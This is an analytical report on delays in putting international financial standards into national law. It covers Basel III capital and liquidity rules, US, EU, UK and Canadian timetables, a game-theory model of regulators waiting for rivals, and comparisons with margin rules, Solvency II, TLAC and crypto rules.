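In July 2009, while the US trials continued, the Committee raised Basel II's requirements for trading and for securitisations, which are bundles of loans resold to investors. The Committee set a deadline of 31 December 2011 for these changes, known as Basel 2.5, and the EU and Japan set the same date. The United States applied the trading rules a year late, in January 2013, and the rest in January 2014. One complication was that the United States had banned the use of credit ratings in capital rules, and the international text relied on them.

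Some members left out parts of the rules because their banks did hardly any of the business those parts covered. Indonesia told the Committee in 2011 that only one of its banks had ever originated a securitisation and that none used its own models for market risk.

### The first Basel III package starts

The Basel Committee published the Basel III text in December 2010, and members promised to start on 1 January 2013. Two and a half weeks before that date, 11 of the 19 jurisdictions (counting the EU as one) had final rules, according to the Committee's *Implementation of the Basel III Framework* (2012). These included Australia, Canada, China, Japan and Switzerland. Seven others, including the United States and the EU, had only drafts, and Turkey did not yet have one. Argentina then finished its rules in time to start on 1 January, while Japan waited until the end of March to fit its banks'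 financial year.

According to the Basel Committee's *Status of adoption of Basel III (capital) regulations* (2013), South Korea told the Committee that its final regulations were complete but that it would introduce them at a suitable time, to keep a level playing field with other major countries. One large jurisdiction's delay can therefore spread to others whose rules are ready.

Brazil started in October 2013 and South Korea in December. The last five members, the United States, the EU, Indonesia, Russia and Turkey, started on 1 January 2014, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress report on implementation of the Basel regulatory framework* (2014). They were a year late, and some still had gaps in their rules. Russia, for instance, did not plan to impose its charge for certain derivative risks until October 2014.

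The US date applied only to the largest banks. All others had until January 2015, as Nutter's *Federal Banking Agencies Approve New Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013) explains. The agencies had published three proposals in August 2012, less than five months before the planned start. They combined these into one final rule, published in the Federal Register (2013) in October, less than three months before it applied. In the EU, the Commission proposed its rules in July 2011, but negotiations between the Parliament and the member states' governments ran into 2013.

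In December 2012 the Committee's chairman, Stefan Ingves, said he expected jurisdictions that started late to join the common timetable at whatever step it had reached, without restarting it. A jurisdiction that began in January 2014 would skip the 3.5% step and begin at 4%. A phase-in with fixed calendar dates can therefore start a year late and still finish on time, but firms have less time to adjust after the rule first applies.

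### The two liquidity standards

A bank can have enough capital and still fail because it runs out of cash. Many banks nearly did early in the 2007 crisis, when lenders that had been renewing short-term loans every few weeks stopped. Basel III therefore added two liquidity ratios.

The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of severe stress. If the bank would pay out €50 billion more than it received over those 30 days, it needs €50 billion of such assets. The net stable funding ratio (NSFR) covers a one-year horizon and requires a bank to fund long-term loans and other hard-to-sell assets from stable sources, such as retail deposits and long-term debt.

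The 2010 text required banks to meet the LCR in full from January 2015. The Committee revised the rule in January 2013, after two years of observation. It kept the start date but lowered the first step to 60% and moved the full requirement to 2019. The example bank would therefore need only €30 billion in 2015. The observation period tested the rule as intended, but it also gave the Committee an opportunity to loosen it.

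Most members kept close to the new schedule. By September 2015 all but two had published final LCR rules, according to Banking Day's *Inconsistent G-SIBs scurry up*. The United States started on time in January 2015, with an 80% minimum, and reached 100% in 2017. The EU started nine months late, in October 2015, but reached 100% in January 2018, a year before the Committee's deadline.

Implementation of the NSFR went worse. The Committee settled the final version in October 2014 and kept the planned start of January 2018. The EU's rule applied from 28 June 2021 and the American one from 1 July 2021, both about three and a half years late. In 2015, before most of this delay occurred, the Committee told the leaders of the G20 group of large economies that implementation of Basel III had "generally been timely".

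Members also varied widely in how many rules they had not adopted. Another Risk.net report, *Uneven Basel rule adoption threatens regulatory arbitrage*, describes a later count of 13 Basel rules whose deadlines had passed. Mexico had not begun to adopt nine of them, China had yet to adopt eight, and the United States seven.

### Planned and actual dates

The dates below show when each rule first applied to the banks it covered, with the years since agreement in brackets. For Basel I, the date is when the first numerical requirement took effect, and for Basel II in the EU and Japan, it is when the simpler methods took effect. For the LCR and NSFR, the years are counted from the revised texts.

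| Standard | Agreed | Planned application | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | July 1988 | End of 1990 (2.5) | End of 1990 (2.5) | Jan 1991 (2.5) | Mar 1991 (2.7) |
| Basel II | June 2004 | End of 2006 (2.5) | Apr 2014 (9.8) | Jan 2007 (2.5) | Mar 2007 (2.8) |
| Basel 2.5 | July 2009 | End of 2011 (2.5) | Jan 2013 (3.5) | Dec 2011 (2.5) | Dec 2011 (2.5) |
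| Basel III capital | Dec 2010 | Jan 2013 (2.0) | Jan 2014 (3.0) | Jan 2014 (3.0) | Mar 2013 (2.3) |
| LCR | Jan 2013 | Jan 2015 (2.0) | Jan 2015 (2.0) | Oct 2015 (2.7) | Mar 2015 (2.2) |
| NSFR | Oct 2014 | Jan 2018 (3.2) | July 2021 (6.7) | June 2021 (6.7) | Sept 2021 (6.9) |

The Committee planned for two to three years between the final text and first application. It allowed three and a half years for Basel II's advanced methods, and four for the LCR, counting from the 2010 text. It planned longer periods for full phase-in: four and a half years for Basel I, six for the LCR and eight for Basel III's common equity requirement.

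Of the 18 actual dates, ten fall within about three months of the plan. Four are nine months to a year late. The other four, the American version of Basel II and the NSFR in all three jurisdictions, are at least three years late. An average delay would hide the differences between these groups.

Delays varied just as much between jurisdictions. Japan was never more than three months late except on the NSFR, while the United States ranged from on time for Basel I and the LCR to more than seven years late for Basel II.

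## Slippage: the Basel package agreed in 2017

The final Basel III package was due to take effect on 1 January 2022, about four years after the Basel Committee agreed on most of the text. In early December 2026, the largest American banks still did not have to follow it.

Only some of those nine years are slippage, because the Committee planned the first four. It also planned for one requirement, the output floor, to take another five years to reach its full level. A country that starts on time can still slip if it then halts the later steps.

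In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the Committee's overseers, the GHOS, moved the start to January 2023 and the end of the phase-in to January 2028. The Committee's progress reports measure from the revised date, so a country that began in January 2023 counts as on time. The original date is the better baseline for forecasting, even though nobody in 2017 could have allowed for Covid. Rules that take years to arrive can be delayed by whatever happens in those years, and a forecaster who excludes each such delay will expect rules too soon.

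### What the package changes

The 2017 package restricts the risk models that large banks have been able to use since Basel II. Banks may no longer rely entirely on their own estimates for loans to large companies and other banks. A standard formula replaces their models for operational risk, which is the risk of losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures.

Where banks can still use their own models, the output floor limits how much those models can reduce required capital. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standard weights, and the total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard figure. Suppose the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. At an 8% minimum, the bank would need €4.8 billion of capital using its models alone and €5.8 billion with the floor.

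The floor starts at 50% and rises by five points a year, except for a last step of 2.5 points. It doesn't affect the example bank until the fourth year, when it reaches 65%. A country can therefore apply the floor on time, but it may not constrain some of the country's banks for years.

The market-risk rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), change how banks measure trading losses. Suppose two trading desks each lose €10 million on their second-worst day out of 100. On the worst day, the first loses €12 million and the second €200 million. The old measure, value at risk, is the loss that a desk should exceed on only one day in 100, which is €10 million for both. The new measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst days. Over the worst two days, that average is €11 million for the first desk and €105 million for the second.

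A bank that wants to use its own trading models must also pass new tests. One compares the profits and losses that a model produces with those the desk would have made. Another requires the bank to find a minimum number of real, verifiable prices over 12 months for each price or rate in the model. The bank needs extra capital for any price or rate it cannot document this way.

The overall increase in the largest banks' capital requirements looks modest. Mok's *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Risk.net, October 2026) reports an estimated 1.8% increase in their Tier 1 requirement, which covers common equity and some hybrid securities. But this is an average, and the effect on single banks can be large, particularly for those with big trading desks or very favourable models.

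### The count in September 2025

At the end of September 2025, nearly three years after the revised start date, the credit-risk rules, the operational-risk rules and the output floor were in effect in around 80% of 27 member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee (2025). The market-risk rules were in effect in nearly 40%. The revised charge for credit valuation adjustment, which covers the risk that a derivative loses value because the other party's credit has worsened, was in effect in nearly 70%.

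Only about a third of members had every revised standard fully in place, according to another Risk.net report, *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. Turkey and India had none of them in full effect.

These percentages depend heavily on the EU. Eight EU countries sit on the Committee in their own right, so a single EU regulation moves the count by about 30 percentage points. The final standards took effect in more than 40% of the jurisdictions during the year to September 2025, and most of those were EU countries, which started in January. If the EU had applied its market-risk rules at the same time, the market-risk figure would have been about two thirds.

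Many members have also been slow to apply the rules they adopted. By September 2024, more than two thirds of members had published final rules for the whole package (Basel Committee, 2024). A year later, about half as many had put all of it into effect.

Members also missed their own forecasts. In mid-2024 the GHOS expected around two thirds of jurisdictions to have implemented all or most of the standards that year, with the rest planning to follow in 2025 (statement reposted in riskcompliance.biz's *Basel III implementation and update on cryptoasset standard* (2024)). In March 2026, after all members had planned to finish, the GHOS reported that about 75% had implemented the standards "or will shortly implement" them, and that the others had communicated their plans (BIS (2026)).

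### The United States

The three US agencies published their first proposal in July 2023, eighteen months after the original start date. Large banks would have begun the transition in July 2025 and complied in full from July 2028, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023). The agencies estimated that the proposal would raise common equity requirements by 16% in aggregate, though they thought most banks already had enough capital to meet them.

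After several American banks failed that March, the agencies went beyond the Basel text and proposed extending the stricter requirements to more banks, generally those with at least $100 billion in assets.

The agencies' own boards were divided over the 2023 proposal. The Federal Reserve's board approved it by four votes to two and the FDIC's by three to two, according to regreport.info's *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30* (2023). Michelle Bowman, one of the dissenters at the Federal Reserve, later became its vice chair for supervision and took charge of the replacement.

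A softer version in 2024 would have raised the capital requirement for global systemically important banks by 9%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), but the agencies never put it out for comment. On 19 March 2026 they rescinded the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

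The largest banks would calculate one set of capital ratios instead of two. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), they would no longer use their own models for credit and operational risk, and their trading models would switch from value at risk to expected shortfall. For other banks, the weight on a company loan would fall from 100% to 95%. The agencies expected total capital in the banking system to decrease modestly, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). In under three years, the United States had gone from a 16% increase to a small cut while implementing the same international agreement.

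The new proposal set no date for the rules to apply. Risk teams struggle to get money and staff for a project without a deadline, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). Banking and housing groups asked the agencies to apply the rules no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, 2026).

On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve should vote on the final rule before the end of the year, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026), a Reuters report. Anadolu Ajansı's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor* reported that she called the work long overdue, more than ten years after the core standards were agreed. Those ten years must be counted from the first Basel III package, because the 2017 agreement was not quite nine years old.

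A December vote would settle only the domestic adoption date. If the agencies also accepted the start date the banks asked for, the rule would apply in 2028, at least ten years after the agreement and six years after the original start date.

### The European Union

The European Commission's draft law of October 2021 already set January 2025 as the start date, three years after the original one, and the EU kept to that date for most of the package.

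The EU treated market risk differently. Its legislators told the European Commission to monitor other countries and allowed it to act if they deviated significantly from the standard. The Commission could postpone the rules by up to two years and soften them for up to three, according to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). It has used both powers to the limit. In July 2024 it postponed the start to January 2026, and in June 2025 to January 2027.

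The EU's second postponement came exactly one month after the GHOS unanimously reaffirmed that members should implement the package in full and as soon as possible. The central bankers and supervisors who make up the GHOS do not control the EU's timetable.

The European Commission had no postponements left, so it softened the rules instead. Its act of 4 June 2026 contains a long list of temporary concessions. For example, the test that compares a model's profits and losses with the desk's becomes monitoring only, so a desk can fail it without any effect on its capital requirement. The most important concession is a multiplier that cancels the increase for any bank whose market-risk requirement would otherwise rise. If a bank needs €100 million of capital under its current method and €130 million under the new one, a multiplier of about 0.77 brings the requirement back to €100 million. The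 bank recalculates the multiplier every three months.

A bank whose requirement would fall under the new rules does not need the multiplier and can use the lower figure. So for three years, the new rules can reduce a European bank's capital requirement for trading but not increase it.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had three months to object, or six with an extension, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. If neither objects, the act applies from 1 January 2027 until the end of 2029. European banks would have to run the new calculations from 2027, but the rules could not raise any bank's capital requirement until January 2030, eleven years after the Basel Committee completed them.

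Reviewers from other countries will examine the EU's rules before then. The Basel Committee plans to publish its assessments of EU and US risk-weight rules in the second quarter of 2029.

### Britain and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, first planned to apply the package from January 2025. It postponed the date three times, finally to January 2027, and cited uncertainty about American plans when it announced the last delay in January 2025. British banks can use internal models under the new market-risk rules only from 2028. The regulator kept January 2030 as the end of the floor's phase-in, so the later start shortens the phase-in by removing its early steps.

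Canada, by contrast, initially kept close to the revised international schedule. Its regulator applied most of the package early in 2023 and the market-risk rules about nine months later. It also set the floor at 65% from the start, when the Committee required only 50%, and planned to reach 72.5% in 2026, two years ahead of the schedule.

In July 2024 Canada's bank regulator put off the next increase in the output floor for a year, and in February 2025 it suspended further increases indefinitely. It left the floor at 67.5% and promised banks at least two years' notice before any rise. The Committee's revised schedule requires 65% in 2026 and 70% in 2027. Canada therefore stays ahead of the schedule for almost two years after the suspension, but it will fall behind in January 2027 because the notice period rules out an increase by then.

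The table shows when each part starts to apply, with the years since agreement in brackets. Slippage is the number of years after the original date of January 2022.

| | Credit risk, operational risk and floor | Slippage | Market risk | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Jan 2022 (4.1) | | Jan 2022 (3.0) | |
| Canada | Feb 2023 (5.2) | 1.1 | Nov 2023 (4.8) | 1.8 |
| European Union | Jan 2025 (7.1) | 3.0 | Jan 2027 (8.0) | 5.0 |
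| United Kingdom | Jan 2027 (9.1) | 5.0 | Jan 2027, models 2028 (8.0) | 5.0 |
| United States | Not yet (9.0 so far) | 4.9 so far | Not yet (7.9 so far) | 4.9 so far |

The American figures are lower bounds, and those for January 2027 hold only if nobody postpones again. Even the original plan, which allowed four years for the main part of the package, was slow compared with earlier accords.

### Waiting for a rival

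The EU and the UK postponed implementation while they waited to see what the United States would do, much as South Korea had waited for larger countries with the first Basel III package. A simple game-theory model shows why a government that wants a rule might still delay it.

Suppose jurisdictions A and B both have large trading banks, and each must decide whether to apply a new rule or wait, without knowing what the other will do. If both apply it, both get a safer financial system and neither loses business. If both wait, they keep the old risks but still compete on equal terms. If only one applies it, its banks lose customers to the other's. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first in each pair.

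| | B applies | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A applies | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A waits | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A is sure that B will apply the rule, A should apply it too, because 3 is better than 2. If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait, because 1 is better than 0. Both outcomes are stable, but both sides prefer the one in which they both apply the rule.

The difficulty arises when A is unsure whether B will apply the rule. Let *p* be the probability that it does. Applying the rule gives A an average of 3*p*, and waiting gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so applying is better only if *p* is above one half. If being the only one to apply it gives A a worse payoff, say −2 instead of 0, the threshold rises to three quarters. Two governments that both want the rule can therefore end up without it, just because neither is confident enough that the other will apply it.

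This fits several things the European Commission has said and done. It justified the first postponement by noting that, as of June 2024, the United States had not made clear when or how it would apply the market-risk rules. It also said that market risk got special treatment because banks can easily sell trading products across borders. Most lending is more local. A bakery in Lyon will not start borrowing from a bank in New York because EU risk weights have changed, and the EU applied the credit-risk rules in 2025 without waiting for the United States.

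Changing one payoff turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If a jurisdiction that waits while its rival applies the rule gets 4, because the business it wins is worth more than the extra safety, then waiting is better whatever the rival does. In that case, a firm American date would not persuade Europe to apply the rule and might even encourage it to wait.

The record slightly favours the first version. Japan and Canada had applied the market-risk rules by mid-2024, when no American rule was imminent, which is hard to explain if waiting is always the better choice. Japan also has large trading banks, so it had something to lose. But when the United States published a proposal in 2026, the EU responded with the multiplier. The European Commission complained that the American text departed from the Basel standard and still gave no start date, and it designed its concessions around deviations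 that other countries had made or were "extremely likely" to make. Besides applying the standard or waiting, then, a government can apply a weaker rule, and its rivals can match that too.

The European Commission's stated reason for postponing the rules may not be its full reason. The law let it postpone them only if other countries deviated, so it had to give that reason whatever its motives were. Banks that dislike a rule because of its cost also have an incentive to talk about foreign competition. The clause itself is better evidence that other countries' actions mattered, because legislators made them a ground for delay before anyone used it.

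The United States was late because its own officials disagreed about how much capital banks should hold, and an administration with different views took office before they had finished. The game does not explain this delay. Nor does a lack of capacity to make bank rules, since the same agencies loosened the leverage rule for the largest banks in 2025. The American dispute then held up the EU and the UK. The three delays on market risk are therefore closer to one observation than to three, and anyone who averages them as independent cases will be too confident in the result.

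### The case that delay improved the rules

Some of the delay may have been useful. The Committee adopted the market-risk rules in January 2016 and soon found technical faults in their calibration. The GHOS asked for a review in December 2017, and the Committee published the corrected version in January 2019. A country that had rushed to apply the 2016 text would have imposed rules that the Committee itself considered faulty.

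Critics of the American proposal of 2023 make a similar argument. Haas, Aguggia and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note in *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* that the proposal was widely criticised for requiring more capital than the Basel standard. A speaker opening a congressional hearing went further, saying that it would have raised costs for home buyers and others without making the system meaningfully more stable (Rev, *Federal Reserve and FDIC Hearing*). Bowman (2026), in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, presented the replacement as a way to remove overlapping requirements and set the rest at the right level.

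The argument is convincing for the years before 2019. Everyone would agree that calibration faults are errors, and the Committee corrected them before it settled the final text, so that time is not part of the lag after the final agreement. The American case is harder to judge. Removing a requirement that counts the same risk twice is an improvement, but the change from a 16% increase to a small decrease also reflects a different opinion about how safe banks should be. Someone who thought the 2023 figure was about right would say the delay made the rule worse.

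Countries also learn little about a rule's flaws by waiting. The European Commission now says that trading desks can fail the profit-and-loss test even when nothing is wrong with their models. Finding such problems requires running the test, either on live desks or in trials, as the EU did when it made banks report their figures under the new rules before those figures were binding. If every country waits for the others, none of them gets that experience.

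In one respect, delay has made the market-risk rules harder to apply. Banks need records of real prices to avoid the extra capital charge, and they had expected to buy many of these from data companies. The data companies have built little to sell, because few banks have adopted the new models and many large countries have put off the rules. The European Commission reports that the charge may therefore be larger than regulators expected, and its June 2026 act lowers the number of prices a bank has to find.

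## Other financial rules, slow and fast

The final Basel III package may be an unusually slow case, so this section compares it with rules that other bodies wrote for derivatives dealers, insurers and crypto firms. Several of those also took years. A few measures applied within months, and one applied the day it was announced.

### Derivatives, insurance and bail-in debt

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Suppose A and B sign a ten-year contract and rates then move in B's favour, so that A would have to pay B €3 million to exit. If A goes bankrupt, B may lose that money. Under margin rules, A must promptly hand over the €3 million as variation margin. Both firms must also set aside initial margin, which covers further price moves during the days it would take to replace the contract after a default. Many derivatives go through a clearing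 house, which stands between the two parties and routinely collects margin. The international margin rules apply to derivatives that don't go through one.

G20 leaders promised in September 2009 to make derivatives markets safer, and in 2011 they added margin requirements to the plan. The Basel Committee and IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, agreed on the standard in September 2013. The largest dealers were to start complying in December 2015, with smaller firms joining each year until December 2019. In 2015 the two bodies delayed the whole schedule by nine months, citing the complexity of the work. The United States and Japan started in September 2016. The EU, which had not finished its detailed rules by then, started in February 2017.

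Regulators delayed the last steps further. The final step would have brought in many funds and smaller firms at once, each needing new legal agreements and custody accounts, so in 2019 the regulators split it in two and gave the smallest firms an extra year. They added another year because of the pandemic. The margin rules first applied to those firms in September 2022, nine years after the standard and 13 years after the first G20 promise. One Basel Committee member adopted the rules only in the year to September 2025, according to the committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025).

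Solvency II, the EU's capital law for insurers, took effect more than three years late, even though it needed no agreement with countries outside the EU. It requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in 200 years. The EU adopted the directive in November 2009 and meant it to apply from November 2012, but it did not apply until January 2016.

Most of the delay came from a dispute about how to value long-term promises. A life insurer that owes a customer €100 in 30 years has to calculate what that debt is worth today, and the result depends on the interest rate it uses. At 4% the debt is worth about €31, and at 2% about €55. The EU had drafted the directive before the euro crisis. As rates fell and bond prices swung, life insurers that had guaranteed their customers a return faced much larger debts on paper. The European Parliament and the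 member states argued until November 2013 over an amending law that would soften the calculation. The original start date was already law, so the EU had to pass two more directives just to postpone it. Insurers may spread part of the increase in their liabilities until 2032, so the rules will be fully phased in 22 years after adoption.

A standard for the largest banks went much better. When such a bank fails, the authorities want to turn some of its debt into shares, so that its investors bear the losses and the bank can keep operating. That works only if the bank has enough debt of a suitable kind. In November 2015 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, agreed the standard, which covers total loss-absorbing capacity, or TLAC. Capital and suitable long-term debt together had to reach 16% of risk-weighted assets in January 2019 and 18% in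 January 2022. A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets and €50 billion of capital would at first need another €30 billion of suitable debt to reach the required €80 billion.

The United States started on the planned date and applied the 18% requirement immediately. Japan followed in March 2019 and the EU in June. The standard gave China's largest banks until 2025. TLAC had some unusual advantages. It covered about 30 banks, which the FSB publicly named each year, and a bank could largely comply by issuing a different kind of bond when its old ones matured. The Federal Reserve had also proposed its own version a few days before the FSB settled the text, so American rule-making was already well under way when the standard was agreed.

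### The travel rule for crypto firms

Cryptoassets are digital tokens, such as Bitcoin, that owners can transfer to one another using a shared computer record called a blockchain. The technology changes quickly and many of the firms were new to regulators, so cryptoasset rules are a closer test of how regulation copes with such an industry.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering. It extended them to crypto firms in October 2018 and settled the details in June 2019. One requirement, the travel rule, applies to crypto what banks already did for wire transfers. When a customer of one exchange sends tokens to a customer of another, the first exchange must immediately and securely tell the second who the sender and recipient are. The second exchange must obtain and keep the same details.

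FATF set no phase-in and scheduled a progress review after 12 months. Like the Basel Committee, it cannot make law, but it can apply stronger pressure. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks can become wary of listed countries.

In its latest yearly update, from July 2026, FATF (2026) counted 91 jurisdictions with a travel-rule law out of 109 that answered the question. Earlier surveys show how the laws spread:

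| Survey | Answered the question | Had passed a law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 | 35 | 39% |
| 2024 | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 2025 | 117 | 85 | 73% |
| 2026 | 109 | 91 | 83% |

The share of responding jurisdictions that reported a travel rule law passed one half between four and five years after agreement. Part of the latest jump came from a drop in responses. Six more jurisdictions reported a law in 2026 than in 2025, but eight fewer answered. If the number of answers had stayed at 117, the share would have been 78%. Of the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF network, 58 did not return the survey, and FATF assumes that they have made no progress. On the other hand, 21 of those that replied ban crypto firms outright and so have little use for a travel rule.

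The date a law passes shows only when a jurisdiction adopted the rule, not when it began enforcing it. Of the 91 jurisdictions, 55 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action on the travel rule, not even a finding or a directive to a firm. (FATF's summary describes this as "almost half", but the figures in the body of the report give 60%.) The other 36 had taken some action, seven years after the rule was agreed. FATF thinks the main reason is that many of the laws are recent. Some supervisors may also be working with firms privately, or have cases in progress.

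The survey answers probably overstate compliance. Nobody verified them, and some countries reported inspecting crypto firms but also said they had never licensed or registered one. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they required crypto firms to have a licence or registration, while FATF's peer assessors found that only 40% of 149 jurisdictions did so satisfactorily. The two groups differ, and some of the assessments are out of date, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the survey overstates compliance. Similarly, MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering body, found that more than 90% of the jurisdictions it reviewed had named a supervisor for crypto firms but only 46% had put the travel rule into operation, as eucrim's *MONEYVAL* reports.

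Counting countries can also exaggerate the gaps. The jurisdictions that FATF considers important for crypto account for about 97% of the world market, according to a separate FATF statement (2026), and a small island without a law matters little if nobody trades there. But a crypto firm can set up on that island and serve customers elsewhere over the internet. About a third of the jurisdictions with licensing rules now require a licence from some firms with no presence in their territory. Even an exchange that obeys the rule may send a customer's details to a foreign exchange that has no system for receiving them. The first countries to legislate therefore got only part of the benefit.

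Meanwhile, the technology developed in ways the rule does not easily cover. People can hold tokens in their own software, known as an unhosted wallet, and send them directly to each other, with no firm involved to collect the details. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such transfers, 58 rated it high. In decentralised finance, or DeFi, programs on a blockchain let people lend and trade without a conventional intermediary. FATF's standards apply if somebody controls the program, but regulators struggle to identify that person. In the 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi arrangement on their territory that fell under the standards, and only two had licensed or registered one.

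The travel rule does not seem exceptionally slow for this sector. In July 2023 the FSB issued broader recommendations on regulating crypto markets. Two years later, 11 of the 28 jurisdictions it reviewed had finished a framework covering the risks to financial stability, according to Payment Expert's *FSB warns 'global' crypto oversight is still local* (2025). Another eight were consulting or finalising, three had partial rules and six were at an early stage. FSB (2025) found that rules for global stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value such as one dollar, lagged behind the rest.

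FATF still allows years for implementation. In June 2025 it agreed changes to the older rule on the details that accompany ordinary cross-border payments, and it expects countries to implement them by the end of 2030, according to ANI's *FATF Consultation on Payment Transparency Guidance* (2026). That gives countries five and a half years, even though the rule applies to firms that supervisors have known for decades.

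### The Basel standard on banks' cryptoassets

The Basel Committee's rule on cryptoassets sorts them into groups that determine how much capital a bank needs to hold against them. An ordinary bond issued as a token can get roughly the same treatment as the bond itself. Some stablecoins can also qualify for lenient treatment if they pass tests of their reserves and stability. The riskiest tokens get a risk weight of 1,250%. Because the capital requirement is 8% of the weighted amount, a bank that holds €10 million of these tokens needs €10 million of capital. The rule also caps a bank's total holdings of the riskier groups.

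The Committee reached agreement faster than usual. According to svlaw.at, it consulted in June 2021 and June 2022 and finished the text on 16 December 2022, which was due to apply from 1 January 2025.

A year later the Committee proposed amendments. In May 2024 the GHOS moved the standard's start date to 1 January 2026 (Markets Media's *Basel Committee Defers Crypto Standard* (2024)). It said the new date would help all members implement the standard "in a full, timely and consistent manner" (quoted in Ledger Insights' *Basel crypto rules for banks delayed to 2026*). The Committee finalised the amendments in July 2024 (the Basel Committee's *Cryptoasset standard amendments* (2024)). Among other changes, the amendments tightened the definition of stablecoins that qualify for lenient treatment.

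In August 2025, four months before a start date that had already been delayed by a year, a group of financial trade associations, including the derivatives industry's FIA, asked the Committee to reconsider the standard itself. They argued that banks' uses for the technology had expanded greatly since 2022 and that many of the standard's premises no longer fit the market (FIA, 2025). American policy had also changed. The Trump administration favoured crypto, and US regulators had made it easier for banks to enter the business, according to Cyprus Mail (2025).

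In November 2025 the Committee agreed to speed up a review of parts of the standard, citing recent market developments (Basel Committee (2025)). On the same day its chair, Erik Thedéen, told the *Financial Times* that the rules needed "a different approach" because the United States and Britain had refused to enact them, according to PYMNTS's *Basel Chair Calls for New Crypto Rules for Banks*. Six weeks later the standard reached its official start date with the review still open.

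The review is also running late. The GHOS endorsed it in March 2026 and promised an update that year, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). The Committee repeated the promise in May, according to BIS. On 3 December 2026 it said the work was continuing and the update would come in the first quarter of 2027, as FinWave Japan's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026) reports. The Committee has not yet decided on any changes.

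Some members went ahead with the standard, including two that adopted it in the year to September 2025, by the Basel Committee's count. But four years after the agreement, large American and British banks still have no date for when it will apply to them. If the Committee agreed a new text during 2027 and allowed its usual two years or more for implementation, the rule would not apply before 2029, over six years after the first agreement.

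The trade associations argued that the crypto market had become larger and more important since 2022. A regulator could treat that growth as a reason to relax a rule that keeps banks out of a mature market, or as a reason to hurry because banks now have more to lose, so it did not settle the matter. The decisive change was that a major jurisdiction had decided it wanted its banks in the business, and the three years between the agreement and the revised start date left plenty of time for that to happen.

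FATF kept the text of its travel rule for crypto while some of the activity moved outside the rule's reach. The Basel Committee reopened the text of its crypto rule before many banks had to comply. A forecaster who measures only the time until a rule applies would miss both outcomes, since the travel rule can be in force but cover a shrinking share of the activity, and the Basel rule may never apply in its agreed form.

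### Measures that took months or less

In February 2009, with confidence in American banks very low, the US authorities announced that they would test the 19 largest banking groups against a severe recession. They published the results on 7 May. Ten of the groups needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, and had until 9 November to get it. Nine met the deadline, and the tenth, a car-loan company called GMAC, later received the money from the Treasury.

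The authorities used their existing supervisory powers rather than writing a new capital standard. The Treasury offered capital to any group that could not find private investors, which made the demand credible. The offer also addressed the risk that justifies long phase-ins, because a failed share sale would not force a bank to collapse or cut off its borrowers.

Europe did something similar during its debt crisis. On 8 December 2011 the European Banking Authority (EBA), a new EU agency, recommended that large banks reach a core capital ratio of 9% by the end of June 2012, after valuing their government bonds at market prices. It put the combined shortfall at €114.7 billion. In October 2012 the EBA reported that 27 banks had strengthened their capital by €115.7 billion, more than their share of the shortfall. It dealt separately with some of the weakest banks, including the Greek ones. Under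 the Basel III timetable, the minimum for common equity was to be only 3.5% in January 2013. The EBA used an easier definition of capital, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but its timetable was clearly faster.

The speed had a drawback, because a bank facing a short deadline meets it in whatever way is quickest. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, compared the banks in the exercise with similar European banks outside it. The banks in the exercise raised their ratios mostly by shrinking their risk-weighted assets, especially their lending, and added hardly any more equity than the others did.

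Regulators relaxed bank rules even faster during Covid. The countercyclical buffer is an extra capital requirement that authorities raise when lending booms and cut in bad times. On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut the UK buffer from 1% of risk-weighted assets to zero, with immediate effect. The next day the European Central Bank let the banks it supervises use capital and liquidity reserves that they would normally have to keep.

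The fourth fast case involved no emergency. Because the leverage ratio ignores risk weights, a bank needs as much capital for a US government bond as for a business loan. The eight largest American banking groups had to meet a 5% ratio, and their main bank subsidiaries 6%. In June 2025 the US agencies proposed to replace these figures with 3% plus half of each group's surcharge for systemic importance, and they later capped the addition for subsidiaries at 1%. The capital required for a subsidiary with $1 trillion of assets would fall from $60 billion to at most $40 billion. The agencies issued the final rule in November 2025. It took effect on 1 April 2026, though banks could adopt it from January.

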